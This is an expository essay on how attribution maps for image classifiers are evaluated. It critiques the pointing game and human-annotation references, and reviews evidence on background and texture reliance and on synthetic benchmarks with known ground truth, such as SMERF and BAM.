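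Evaluations of language models have a similar problem. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined automatic measures meant to detect when a model's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached its answer. Three of the measures worked moderately well on correct answers, but none was detectably better than chance on 270 incorrect ones. A prompted judge did better, though its score still fell from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on incorrect ones. Written reasoning is very different from an attribution map, so this is only a parallel, but here too, testing only on correct answers would have greatly overstated how well the measures work.

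### What can a hit or a miss mean?

Even if every image had a suitable box, the result would be hard to interpret, because whether a map scores a hit depends on both whether the map is faithful and whether the model relies on the annotated region.

| | Model relies on the annotated region | Model relies on something outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful map | Hit | Miss |
| Unfaithful map | Hit or miss, by luck | Hit or miss, by luck |

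The game records only a hit or a miss, so the experimenter cannot tell whether a miss means the method failed or correctly showed that the model relied on the background. A hit is also ambiguous, because the map may be faithful or may have landed on the object by chance.

The columns of the table do not correspond to right and wrong predictions. A model can rely on the right object and give it the wrong name, as ResNet-18 apparently did with the tiger shark. The acoustic guitar that Inception called electric is a similar case, since the fretboard would lie inside a box around the guitar. Models probably often make the same kind of error when they confuse similar breeds of dog. A faithful map of such an error scores a hit, but the hit does not explain why the name was wrong.

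A model can also be right because of evidence outside the annotated box. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict about 18,000 tags from 6 million stock photographs, without location labels. In one family photograph, its map for "couple" highlighted the two adults, while its map for "father" mostly highlighted the child. They treated this as an insight into the classifier, whose understanding of "father" may depend strongly on the presence of a child. Yet when the map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, they counted it as a failure, along with a similar mix-up between skis and ski poles.

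In each of these pictures, the network seems to have learned that two things often appear together. Zhang and colleagues judged the pictures differently because they were interpreting the classifier in the family photograph and trying to locate an object in the others. If they had played the pointing game on "father" with a box around the man, pointing to the child would have counted as a miss. They did not test either interpretation by changing the picture, for instance by covering the child to see whether the score for "father" dropped.

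Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this uncertainty the blame problem. It arises when an explanation does badly in a test and nobody can tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault. The paper is about black-box methods such as LIME and does not discuss the pointing game, but it does cover tests that compare explanations with human ones. These tests assume that an explanation is accurate if it resembles what a person would say, which requires the model to solve the task with the same logic as people. Akhavan Rahnama objects that such studies present no analysis to check this. If the model has learned a different logic, the researchers end up blaming the explanation.

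A direct check would compare the explanation with each feature's true importance to the model. But as Akhavan Rahnama points out, someone who could read that importance off a black-box model would not need the explanation. Although the definition mentions only poor results, the same difficulty applies to good ones, because a method can get credit for lucky hits.

The method proposed in *Ablation Path Saliency*, for example, scored 49.3% in the pointing game on 1,000 COCO images, compared with 57.1% for Grad-CAM. The paper does not establish whether the lower score reflects a basic limit of the method, an instability that better settings might fix, or no deficiency at all. It describes the method as faithful by construction, so the extra misses might show greater sensitivity to odd behaviour by the classifier. It also notes that misses can be the most insightful cases, because they suggest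 that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the image. That may be true, but the same defence could be made for any method with a low score, and the score cannot be used to check it.

The paper also makes a good argument for the game. If existing methods score highly, the classifier must base many of its decisions on the objects themselves, so a useful new method should score about as well. This is somewhat convincing on these COCO images, where always pointing at the centre scores only 26.0%. A map unrelated to the classifier would have to locate the objects some other way, though a detector of prominent objects might do that. But the argument concerns what the classifier usually does, and gives no reason to expect hits when the classifier is wrong.

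### When better explanations lower the score

A simple calculation shows how large the problem could be. It is an illustration with chosen numbers, not an estimate for a real network. Suppose that an experimenter computes maps for the predicted label and scores them against the true label's annotation, so that every image receives a score. Let:

- f = the share of maps that are faithful
- r = the share of cases in which the model relies on the annotated region
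- b = the share of unfaithful maps that score a hit

Assume that a faithful map scores a hit exactly when the model relies on the annotated region, and that whether a map is faithful is independent of where the model's reliance lies. Faithful maps then contribute f·r to the score and unfaithful maps contribute (1 − f)·b:

score = f·r + (1 − f)·b = b + f·(r − b)

The score changes by r − b when all the maps are faithful instead of none. If r is less than b, the score falls as the share of faithful maps rises.

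Now suppose that the classifier is right on 80% of images and relies on the annotated region in 85% of those cases. On the 20% that it gets wrong, it relies on that region in only 10% of cases. Let b be 0.70, which is about what the centre baseline scores on VOC07. The scores, in per cent, are:

| Share of maps that are faithful | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | All predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
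| None | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Half | 77.5 | 40 | 70 |
| All | 85 | 10 | 70 |

A perfectly faithful method scores 15 points higher than a useless one on correct predictions and 60 points lower on wrong ones. Correct predictions are four times as common, so the differences cancel out (0.8 × 15 = 12 and 0.2 × 60 = 12) and both methods score 70% overall.

In the middle row, a miss is better evidence of a faithful map than a hit is. Out of 100 wrong predictions, 50 have faithful maps, which produce 5 hits and 45 misses. The other 50 have unfaithful maps, which produce 35 hits and 15 misses. Faithful maps therefore account for 5 of the 40 hits (one in eight) and 45 of the 60 misses (three in four).

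The result also changes with the classifier's accuracy. Cai describes this confounder, although here it arises with the predicted label as the target. With the other numbers unchanged, a perfectly faithful method would score 77.5% on a classifier that is right 90% of the time and 62.5% on one that is right 70% of the time. A useless method would score 70% on both, so the experimenter would pick the faithful method with the first classifier and the useless one with the second.

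Discarding the wrong predictions leaves the column for correct predictions, where faithfulness does raise the score, but only if b is below 0.85. A salient-object detector, which ignores the classifier, might hit the box 95% of the time. It would then beat a perfectly faithful method by 10 points.

Harder images help with the overall ranking. On COCO, the centre baseline scores 27.7%. With that value for b, a perfectly faithful method would still score 70% overall, while a useless one would score only 27.7%. But on the wrong predictions alone, the perfect method would score almost 18 points lower than the useless one.

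The tie at 70% depends on the assumed numbers, some of which may understate the perfect method's advantage. Misclassified photographs may contain smaller or less central objects, which would make lucky hits rarer. If b were 0.43 for wrong predictions, close to the centre baseline on the difficult VOC07 images, the perfect method would score about 5 points higher overall. The assumed r of 0.10 for wrong predictions is also low. If most errors come from misnaming the right object, r could be above b, and faithfulness would then raise the score on errors as well.

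The calculation also treats every map as either faithful or unfaithful, but faithfulness is a matter of degree. A model may rely partly on a dog and partly on the grass around it, and a single highest point cannot represent both. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a method that always highlights the main object will be roughly faithful only when the model relies on that object. Such a method could score close to 100% while revealing none of the errors that came from the background.

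The most important unknown is r for wrong predictions. An experimenter needs r to interpret the score, but finding it requires knowing what the model relied on, which the attribution map is supposed to show. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose reasons they already know. In one such experiment, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that a change too small for people to notice lowered the pointing-game score from 100% to 0% without affecting the model's accuracy.

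## Must a model use the same regions as people?

Comparing a map with a human annotation tests the map only if the model relies on what the annotator marked. Poerner and colleagues objected that a model may rely on something else. They wrote that a good explanation method "should not reflect what humans attend to, but what task methods ...", where "task methods" means the classifiers. In their example, the surname Kolstad appears mostly in electronics posts, but an annotator has no reason to mark it. If a classifier relies on the name, a map that correctly ranks it first counts as a miss.

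Poerner and colleagues did not test whether deleting the name changed the prediction, and one surname cannot show how often such clues matter. The objection is strong if models can do well without the marked region and often do. Evidence about what models do cannot by itself settle whether anyone should accept such a model.

### Can a model do well without the marked region?

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for small sets of pixels that are enough for a network on their own. Their procedure starts from a whole photograph and replaces pixels with a neutral value one by one, each time choosing the pixel whose removal costs the network the least confidence. The pixels that survive longest matter most. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels S for which

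confidence in class c, given only the pixels in S ≥ τ

where c is the class that the network predicted for the whole photograph and τ is a threshold, such as 0.99.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, these subsets took up less than 5% of the image on average at the 0.99 threshold. Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of every test image and blanked out the rest. ResNet18 networks classified 95.2% of whole images correctly, 94.8% when they saw only the selected pixels, and 10.1%, which is chance, when they saw a random 5%. Four people shown only the selected pixels got 19.2% right on 100 images, while an earlier estimate put human accuracy on whole images at about 94%.

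To test whether networks are simply overconfident about strange inputs, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks reached 95.0% accuracy on the selected pixels of new images, so the pixels seem to carry real information about the class. However, the first network chose the pixels and had probably fitted its training images well, so the positions of the pixels could themselves reveal the label. Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the predicted class to avoid revealing the true class of misclassified images, but this does not solve the problem for images that the first network classified correctly.

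They found similar behaviour on ImageNet. Inception v3 needed, on average, about 9% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels clustered near the borders, although the labelled objects are mostly near the centre. For a pizza, the pixels followed the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. A map that highlighted these pixels would usually miss the object's bounding box.

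But pixels that are enough on their own for a prediction are not necessarily the reason for it. A photograph can contain several sufficient subsets, and a second search procedure found different ones on CIFAR-10, with many more pixels at the edges. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) shows an insect that a network recognised from the background alone, and also recognised on some other backgrounds. In such a case, a map that highlights the insect and a map that highlights the background both mark evidence the network can use, but the pointing game counts only the insect map as correct.

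The pixel subsets also differ from network to network. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's selected pixels to a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, the second network's accuracy was 25.8%. Human annotation is the same for every network, so it cannot precisely match what each one uses.

Some clues may be invisible to people. Xiao and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues for the claim that models rely on correlations that humans do not perceive. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* shows that invisible patterns can strongly affect a model's output. An untrained VGG-16 network got 0.1% of ImageNet photographs right. After the researchers altered each photograph very slightly to raise the score of the true class, the same untrained network got 99.96% right. No annotator could have marked these changes.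 However, the researchers added the patterns themselves, so the experiment does not show that ordinary photographs contain them.

### How much do models use the background?

Xiao and colleagues measured how much networks rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. They also tested networks trained on whole photographs, pasting each object onto a background from its own class and onto one from a random class. Both versions contain the artefacts of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. Accuracy was higher with same-class backgrounds, by 6 to 14 percentage points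 for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on photographs from the nine classes.

The finding that about 35% of the images needed their background for a correct answer comes from networks trained on only about 45,000 photographs. It also counts every image that the network got right in the original but wrong on a random background, so the pasting itself may have caused some of these failures. The gap of 6 to 14 points is a better guide to networks in ordinary use at the time. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background, although they were also better at using it when they were shown nothing else.

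In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The networks included vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. Cutting out the object and placing it on a plain background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. When the object was painted out of the scene instead, six representative networks still identified it 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

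Bersch and colleagues also varied how badly object and background matched. A classifier's last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and they defined the distance between two classes as

distance(i, j) = 1 − cosine similarity of the weights for i and j

which they standardised and averaged over ten classifiers. They then pasted objects onto backgrounds at increasing distances. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 networks, by 9 to 19 points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst. The result depends on this definition of distance. Features from separately trained networks gave the same decline, but distances taken from text or from a dictionary of word meanings gave different curves. So what confuses the networks is a mismatch by visual standards learned from images, which need not be the mismatch a person would notice.

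On this evidence, most current image classifiers rely more on the object than on the background, but still rely a good deal on the background. These are averages, though, and a score for explanations of errors depends on what models rely on when they are wrong. Bersch and colleagues provide some evidence on this from 75,000 composite images. For one vision transformer, they decoded which class each patch's internal representation favoured. Among patches that favoured either the object or the background in the last layer, most favoured the object when the network was right, but they were evenly split or leaned towards the background when it was wrong.

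In some of the errors, many patches still favoured the correct object, but the network's final answer was wrong. Bersch and colleagues corrected some of these errors by re-ranking the classes according to the patches, which raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they analysed. In such a case, an attribution map for the true label might well peak on the object and score a hit without explaining anything about the mistake. This evidence is only suggestive, because decoding patches shows what information is present in the network, not what caused the output.

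Carter and colleagues found that the sufficient subsets of misclassified CIFAR-10 images were consistently smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have made the subsets larger, because fewer pixels can be removed before confidence falls below the threshold. People also find smaller subsets harder to recognise. Neither study measures how often an error comes from outside the human-annotated box, but both suggest that people's marks are a worse guide to the model's reasons when the model is wrong.

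### The same region for a different reason

A model can use exactly the same region of an image as a person but rely on different features within it. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of those from the network ResNet-50. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, the network's figure was 81%.

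Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the image. The people in the study also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

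Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy people and networks kept. They cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed it to reduce texture, or removed its colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified versions of the same 800 photographs. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy retained.

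| | Pieces shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Pieces shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The researchers conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts, and that better training brings networks closer to people. Comparisons down a column are more reliable than comparisons across a row, because the filters are not equally strong. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore look less dependent on texture just because more of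 the texture remained. The researchers also took most of their photographs from those that a ResNet50 had classified most confidently.

This dispute matters less for the pointing game than the evidence on backgrounds does. The elephant skin covers the cat, so a map of a network that relies on the skin can still peak inside a box around the cat and score a hit. So can a map of a network that uses the outline of one ear. Because a box doesn't identify which property of the region the model used, a high score doesn't show that the model recognises things the way people do.

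### Do people and models mark the same features?

Some researchers have asked people for more detailed annotations than boxes. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used maps from ClickMe, a game in which a person uncovers the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising it while a partner tries to name the object. The game has produced maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues compared these with gradient maps of 84 networks by ranking the pixels in each map by importance and correlating the ranks. They then divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human players, so that a network as close to people as people are to each other would score 100%.

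DenseNet121 matched the human maps best, scoring 38%, a correlation of about 0.25. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, scored 22%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment with people fell as accuracy rose. People tended to choose parts, such as an animal's face or the spade of a shovel, and used less of the surroundings than the networks did. As a control, the researchers used the average of all the human maps, which is the same for every photograph and mostly marks the centre. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than this average did.

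Fel and colleagues used an attribution method to measure what each network relied on, so a low score could mean that gradient maps explain the newer networks poorly rather than that those networks rely on different regions from people. The ClickMe maps are also not purely human, because the partner in that game is a neural network, VGG16. To address these problems, the researchers repeated the comparison with maps of 200 photographs from an earlier version of the game in which both players were people. They also ran a behavioural test in which 199 people had about half a second to say whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of its important pixels visible. The trade-off between accuracy and alignment appeared in all three datasets. The behavioural test makes the finding credible because it compares how people and networks use the visible features without needing a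 map of the network.

This need not conflict with Burgert and colleagues' finding that some of the modern networks are closer to people, because the two studies measure different things. A network can rely on shape and texture in roughly the same proportions as people do and still use different parts of the picture.

### Do high scores show that the classifier uses the object?

*Ablation Path Saliency* argues that high scores show classifiers using the objects. This argument is stronger for some methods, such as RISE, than for others. RISE covers random parts of a picture thousands of times and records how the class score changes, so it can find a sheep only through the sheep's effect on that score. On the full COCO collection it scored 54.7%, about twice the centre baseline and close to Grad-CAM's 57.3%. It is hard to see how RISE could do this if the score for "sheep" did not depend on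 the sheep.

The success of RISE therefore supports the claim for the score of the labelled class in roughly half of the trials, but it does not show what happened in the rest.

The experiments with swapped backgrounds change the picture and observe the prediction, so they show more directly than the pointing game that classifiers mostly use objects. Anyone who has those results does not need the pointing game to learn this.

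### Can a flawed reference still rank methods?

Poerner and colleagues conceded that even their own automatic tests had an "imperfect ground truth", since a positive restaurant review, for instance, may contain negative sentences. They advised readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously but argued that the scores are still valid for comparing methods. They did not make this argument for human annotation, but it is a natural way to defend it, and their results can partly test that defence.

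They scored the same networks in two ways. The first used the human word list. For the second, they shuffled sentences from many messages, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents, and counted a hit if the map's top word came from a message in the group the network had predicted. The table shows the hit rates, in per cent, for two of the five networks, a GRU and a QLSTM, which both read text in sequence. One version of LIMSSE uses the network's numerical scores, and the other uses only its final label.

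| Method | GRU, hybrid documents | GRU, human word list | QLSTM, hybrid documents | QLSTM, human word list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIMSSE, with scores | 85 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 82 | 85 | 85 | 81 |
| Blanking one word at a time | 78 | 77 | 77 | 10 |
| LIMSSE, with labels only | 78 | 52 | 80 | 54 |
| Random word | 20 | 9 | 22 | 6 |

The two tests agree on the best methods but not on the others. Blanking single words and the labels-only version of LIMSSE score equally on the GRU by the hybrid test, but are 25 points apart by the human list. On the QLSTM, the human list puts them 44 points apart in the opposite order. Neither test records what the networks used, so the table does not show which is right. It does show that the ranking of methods outside the leading ones may depend heavily on the choice of reference.

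A flawed reference ranks two methods correctly under fairly strict conditions. Both must explain the same network on the same inputs, the network must usually rely on the marked region, and the unfaithful maps of one method must not land in that region more often than those of the other. The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that a network relies on the marked words in 60% of documents. Method A is faithful 80% of the time, and its unfaithful maps highlight the marked words 10% of the time, so it scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. Method B is faithful 60% of the time, but it tends to highlight words that sound typical of the topic, and its unfaithful maps highlight the marked words 70% of the time. It scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.64 and ranks above A despite being less faithful. When the network's predictions are wrong, it is also doubtful that the network usually relies on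 the marked region, so the order may reverse even if both methods' unfaithful maps land there equally often.

### Should a model use the marked region?

Another defence is that models often ignore the marked region but shouldn't. *A Unified Study* takes this view of the pointing game. It argues that researchers should treat a mismatch with the annotation as a fault in the model, not in the explanation, because explanations are meant to reveal such mismatches.

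This is true when the map is faithful, but not as a general rule. The same paper notes that an unfaithful explanation of a sensible model will also get a low score, so a low score alone can't show whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Agreement with people can measure a model only after some other test has shown that the maps are faithful.

It is also unclear whether a model should keep to the marked region. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which were there because dermatologists had already suspected cancer. A model should not rely on a clue like that. But people also use context to recognise things, and some tasks suit different cues from those that work for household objects. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite images lean on texture, and that networks for many medical images lean on colour.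 It is more useful to ask whether a clue will still hold where the model will be used. Kolstad's name is a good clue only while he writes about the same subject, and bamboo is a good clue for pandas only when they are photographed near it. A box drawn around the object excludes all such clues, whether or not they will hold.

People who do want a model to use the marked region can train it to. Ross and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2017: an annotator marks the parts of the input that should not matter, and training penalises the network for large gradients there. Fel and colleagues did it with the ClickMe maps. During training, their networks minimised

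loss = classification error + λ₁ × (difference between the network's map and the human map) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. The method compares the maps at several levels of blur and considers only the parts that score above each map's average. Four types of network, including VGG16 and a vision transformer, became both more accurate and closer to people than the same types trained in the usual way.

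After such training, overlap with human marks is no longer an independent test. Rao and colleagues (2023) trained networks to increase the share of a map's total score that lies inside the box, which is the quantity that the energy-based pointing game reports. A high score on that game then shows that the training worked, but not that the maps are faithful. It is also weak evidence that the network has changed its reasons, because maps can change while predictions stay the same. *A Unified Study* demonstrated this in a linear model by raising the weight of one corner pixel equally for every class, which moved the peak of every map out of the box. Raising the weight of a pixel that always lies inside the box could move the peaks into it, and a network trained to produce the right maps might learn a similar trick.

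Testing on new images, as Fel and colleagues did, rules out memorised maps but not this trick. A better check is to change the images themselves. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, without using any attribution maps. On new images of this kind, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on ordinary photographs. On backgrounds alone its accuracy fell to 15%, close to chance, so it had stopped using the background. It was somewhat less accurate on the original photographs, where the background helps. The researchers also show gradient maps of two images, which highlight more of the object than the maps from the network trained on ordinary photographs. These maps are a small piece of independent evidence, because nobody had trained the network to produce them.

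A plausible explanation can be useful whatever the model did. If someone only wants to find the sheep in a photograph, overlap with a box is the right measure. The case for plausibility is weaker when someone has to decide whether to trust a prediction. Carter and colleagues warn that methods biased towards human expectations may lead users to think a model works as intended when it does not. Users do need explanations they can understand, and a scatter of pixels that four people could barely interpret is of little use to them, however accurate it is. But an explanation can be easy to understand without being what anyone expected. A map that clearly highlights the sky above a traffic light would score zero on overlap with a box around the light, but a driver would want to know about it.

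## What happens when the model's real reasons are known?

Researchers can avoid the blame problem by building a model, or its training data, so that they know which features the model relies on. These features are the model-based ground truth, and a map that does not match them is inaccurate regardless of what a person would have marked.

### A classifier with readable weights

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone can read its reasons from its weights. Wang and Wang, in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, trained one on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their classifier was sparse, meaning that training pushed many of its weights to zero. Its score for a digit class c is

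score(c) = Σ w(c, j) × x(j)

where x(j) is the value of pixel j, w(c, j) is that pixel's weight for class c, and the sum runs over all pixels. Each product is exactly what one pixel adds to the score, so a map of these products is a faithful explanation of the score by construction.

Wang and Wang drew a tight box around each digit and scored the classifier's maps with the pointing game, allowing no margin. The classifier got 79.51% of the digits right, and its maps scored 100%. They then changed the top left pixel's weight from zero to the same nonzero value for all ten classes, which moved the peak of every map into that corner. Accuracy stayed the same because every class score rose equally. The pointing-game score fell to 0%, although the maps were as exact as before.

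This proves that a perfectly faithful explanation of a class score can fail the game completely. But it depends on which number the map explains. Someone who wants to know why the classifier chose 7 over 1 is asking about the difference between two scores:

score(7) − score(1) = Σ [w(7, j) − w(1, j)] × x(j)

The corner has the same weight for both digits, so it cancels out of a map that explains the difference between their scores. It also cancels out of a map that explains the probability of 7, because probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Both maps would be the same before and after the change, and so would their pointing-game scores. The example therefore shows a weakness in applying the pointing game to maps of raw scores, which are the usual kind. It doesn't show a classifier with a strange reason for its decisions, because the corner never affects them.

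Background pixels in MNIST have the value 0, and any weight times 0 is 0, so the corner could have the largest product only if the researchers had first shifted the pixel values. The paper does not mention doing this.

### A network that has learned nothing

Wang and Wang also computed maps for the untrained VGG-16. It classified 99.956% of ImageNet photographs correctly after they altered the pictures in 30 small steps, like an adversarial attack in reverse. A trained VGG-16 gets 72.230% of the original photographs right. Untrained versions of AlexNet and MnasNet went from about 0.1% to about 65%.

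Grad-CAM maps of the trained VGG-16 neatly highlighted the objects. Maps of the untrained one did not, even when it classified the altered photographs correctly. The untrained network had not learned to recognize objects, so a neat outline would have been more suspicious. A person judging the maps by appearance would still conclude that Grad-CAM had failed. Discarding misclassified images would not prevent this mistake, because almost every photograph would remain.

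The test shows that a faithful map can look wrong even when the model's prediction is correct. It does not show that the Grad-CAM maps were faithful, because nobody knows which pixels mattered to the untrained network. Wang and Wang call the changes imperceptible, but they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 and did not state the scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, many of the changes would be visible.

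In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had already turned the comparison between trained and random networks into a general check. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones and computed the maps again, as described in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019). Some methods produced maps that looked identical, which therefore could not have reflected what the network had learned. A related check randomises the training labels. Only a few methods, including the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, passed both checks, according to *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022).

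These checks need no human annotation, and they work the same way whether a prediction is right or wrong. However, a map that changes when the network changes can pass these checks and still highlight the wrong thing.

### Planting a rule in the training data

Kim and colleagues set a harder test, called SMERF. A network that detects baseball bats might rely on the bat, or on the player and glove that usually appear with it. SMERF simplifies this problem by using a letter for the bat, a large box for the glove and a small box for the player.

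Each image measures 64 × 64 pixels and has white shapes at random positions on a black background. It contains the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and it may contain a box of 10 × 10 pixels, a box of 4 × 4 pixels, both or neither. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, which the researchers call buckets. They labelled the buckets 0 or 1 according to seven different rules and trained a separate network on each:

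| Setting | Rule for the label |
| --- | --- |
| Simple, letter | A gives 0, B gives 1 |
| Simple, box | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex, both boxes | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional 1 | With the small box: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0. Without the small box: the letter decides |
| Conditional 2 | With the large box: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0. Without the large box: the letter decides |
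| Conditional 3 | With the small box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional 4 | With the large box: the letter decides. Without it: 1 if the small box is present, otherwise 0 |

The researchers left out buckets without a letter when a rule needed one. They tested each network on new images from every bucket to confirm that it had learned its rule. Some buckets differ in only one object, so comparing them shows whether that object affects the answer. Accuracy was 100% in every bucket for the two simple rules and between 90% and 100% for the other rules.

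With the rules confirmed, Kim and colleagues knew which objects a map should highlight. In the second simple setting, the network ignores the letter and relies on the large box. If the researchers had scored its maps against an outline of the letter, as a human annotation of the "bat" would require, a map that perfectly highlighted the box would have scored zero.

They tested ten methods. They kept the highest-scoring pixels in each map, as many as the relevant objects contain, and counted an average IoU above 0.5 as correct, a threshold they consider lenient. Most methods passed on average for the simple rules, though all did badly in some cases. No method passed for the complex rules.

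Kim and colleagues also measured the share of the map's total score that fell on the relevant objects. This measure uses the formula of the energy-based pointing game, with a known region in place of a human-drawn box. It accounts for score on irrelevant objects that IoU can miss. In their example, every pixel of the relevant object scores 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object scores 0.8. IoU uses only the highest-scoring pixels, so the map gets a perfect IoU of 1, although about a quarter of its total score lies on the irrelevant object.

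By this second measure, three methods (integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT) narrowly reached 0.5 on average for the complex rules, but their scores varied widely between buckets. Only one variant of relevance propagation passed in every bucket of a complex setting, and only for the rule about both boxes. The plain gradient, which had passed the randomisation checks, did poorly even on the simple rules.

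The methods tended to spread their scores over everything in the picture. As the number of objects rose, the share of the scores on the relevant ones fell, even though the network's rule stayed the same. Maps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule. The main reason to compute a map is to find out what the network relies on, but an engineer could not have used these maps to tell whether it relied on the letter or the boxes.

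Some of the low scores may come from the difficulty of marking something that is absent. For example, under the rule "conditional 2", the answer for an image with the large box and a B is 0 because there is no small box. The ground truth requires the map to highlight the large box, but the absence of the small one matters just as much, and the small box could have been almost anywhere in the black area. Most methods had their lowest scores on this combination. However, they mainly highlighted the letter, which has no effect on the answer here, and the difficulty of marking an absent box does not justify that mistake.

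Black squares with white shapes are also a long way from photographs. *AttributionLab* (2023), which presents another fully synthetic benchmark, makes the usual defence that such a setting may look primitive but allows a method to be examined thoroughly before anyone deploys it. Kim and colleagues expect their scores to be roughly an upper limit on what the methods can do in realistic conditions. As some support for this, when they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell well below 0.5, even for the simple rules. Failing on white boxes is therefore a reason to be suspicious of a method, but passing doesn't show that it works on X-rays.

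SMERF has a more basic limit for wrong predictions. The networks made few errors, and Kim and colleagues do not score those errors separately. The planted rule would also be a poor guide to them, because a network that outputs 1 when its rule gives 0 did not follow the rule on that image, and the experimenter no longer knows what it relied on.

### Adding known clues to photographs

Yang and Kim's benchmark, BAM, is closer to natural images. It contains 100,000 pictures made by pasting objects from one photo collection into scenes from another. Each of ten kinds of object appears equally often in each of ten kinds of scene, so knowing the scene doesn't help predict the object. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network's did not fall.

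They could therefore be confident that the object matters more to the object network than to the scene network, without knowing exactly how much it matters to either. Their main score uses only this comparison:

model contrast = (average map score on the object, object network) − (average map score on the object, scene network)

A method that just highlights the most prominent thing in the picture gives both networks the same map, so its contrast is zero, even though it would do well in the pointing game.

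Yang and Kim computed the contrast only on correctly classified images, so that "classifiers' mistakes are not propagated to attribution methods". This precaution makes sense when the reference is a human label but is less necessary here. If the object network mistakes a dog for a bird, it has probably still relied on the dog's pixels, since it cannot do its task without the object. BAM could therefore have been used to score at least some explanations of errors.

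They also varied how useful an object was as a clue. In one version, they pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest and into no other scene. The network trained on these pictures recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and 78% without it. For a second network, trained with the dog in every kind of scene, the figures were 95% and 93%. A faithful explanation method should give the dog more weight in the first network than in the second.

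Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a network can identify a scene from the background alone, even when a foreground object is a perfect clue. The drop from 97% to 78% partly answers this objection, because it shows that the first network did use the dog. But the network would have been right without the dog in most of the pictures, and nobody can say how much the dog contributed in any one of these. The comparison is therefore sound as an average over many pictures but weaker as a ground truth for a single picture.

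Zhou and colleagues make the same objection, with stronger evidence, to a benchmark that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2020. The benchmark contains pictures of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicts the animal. Adebayo and colleagues found that a network could classify the backgrounds alone with high accuracy, and concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. The network could use either clue, so a map that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

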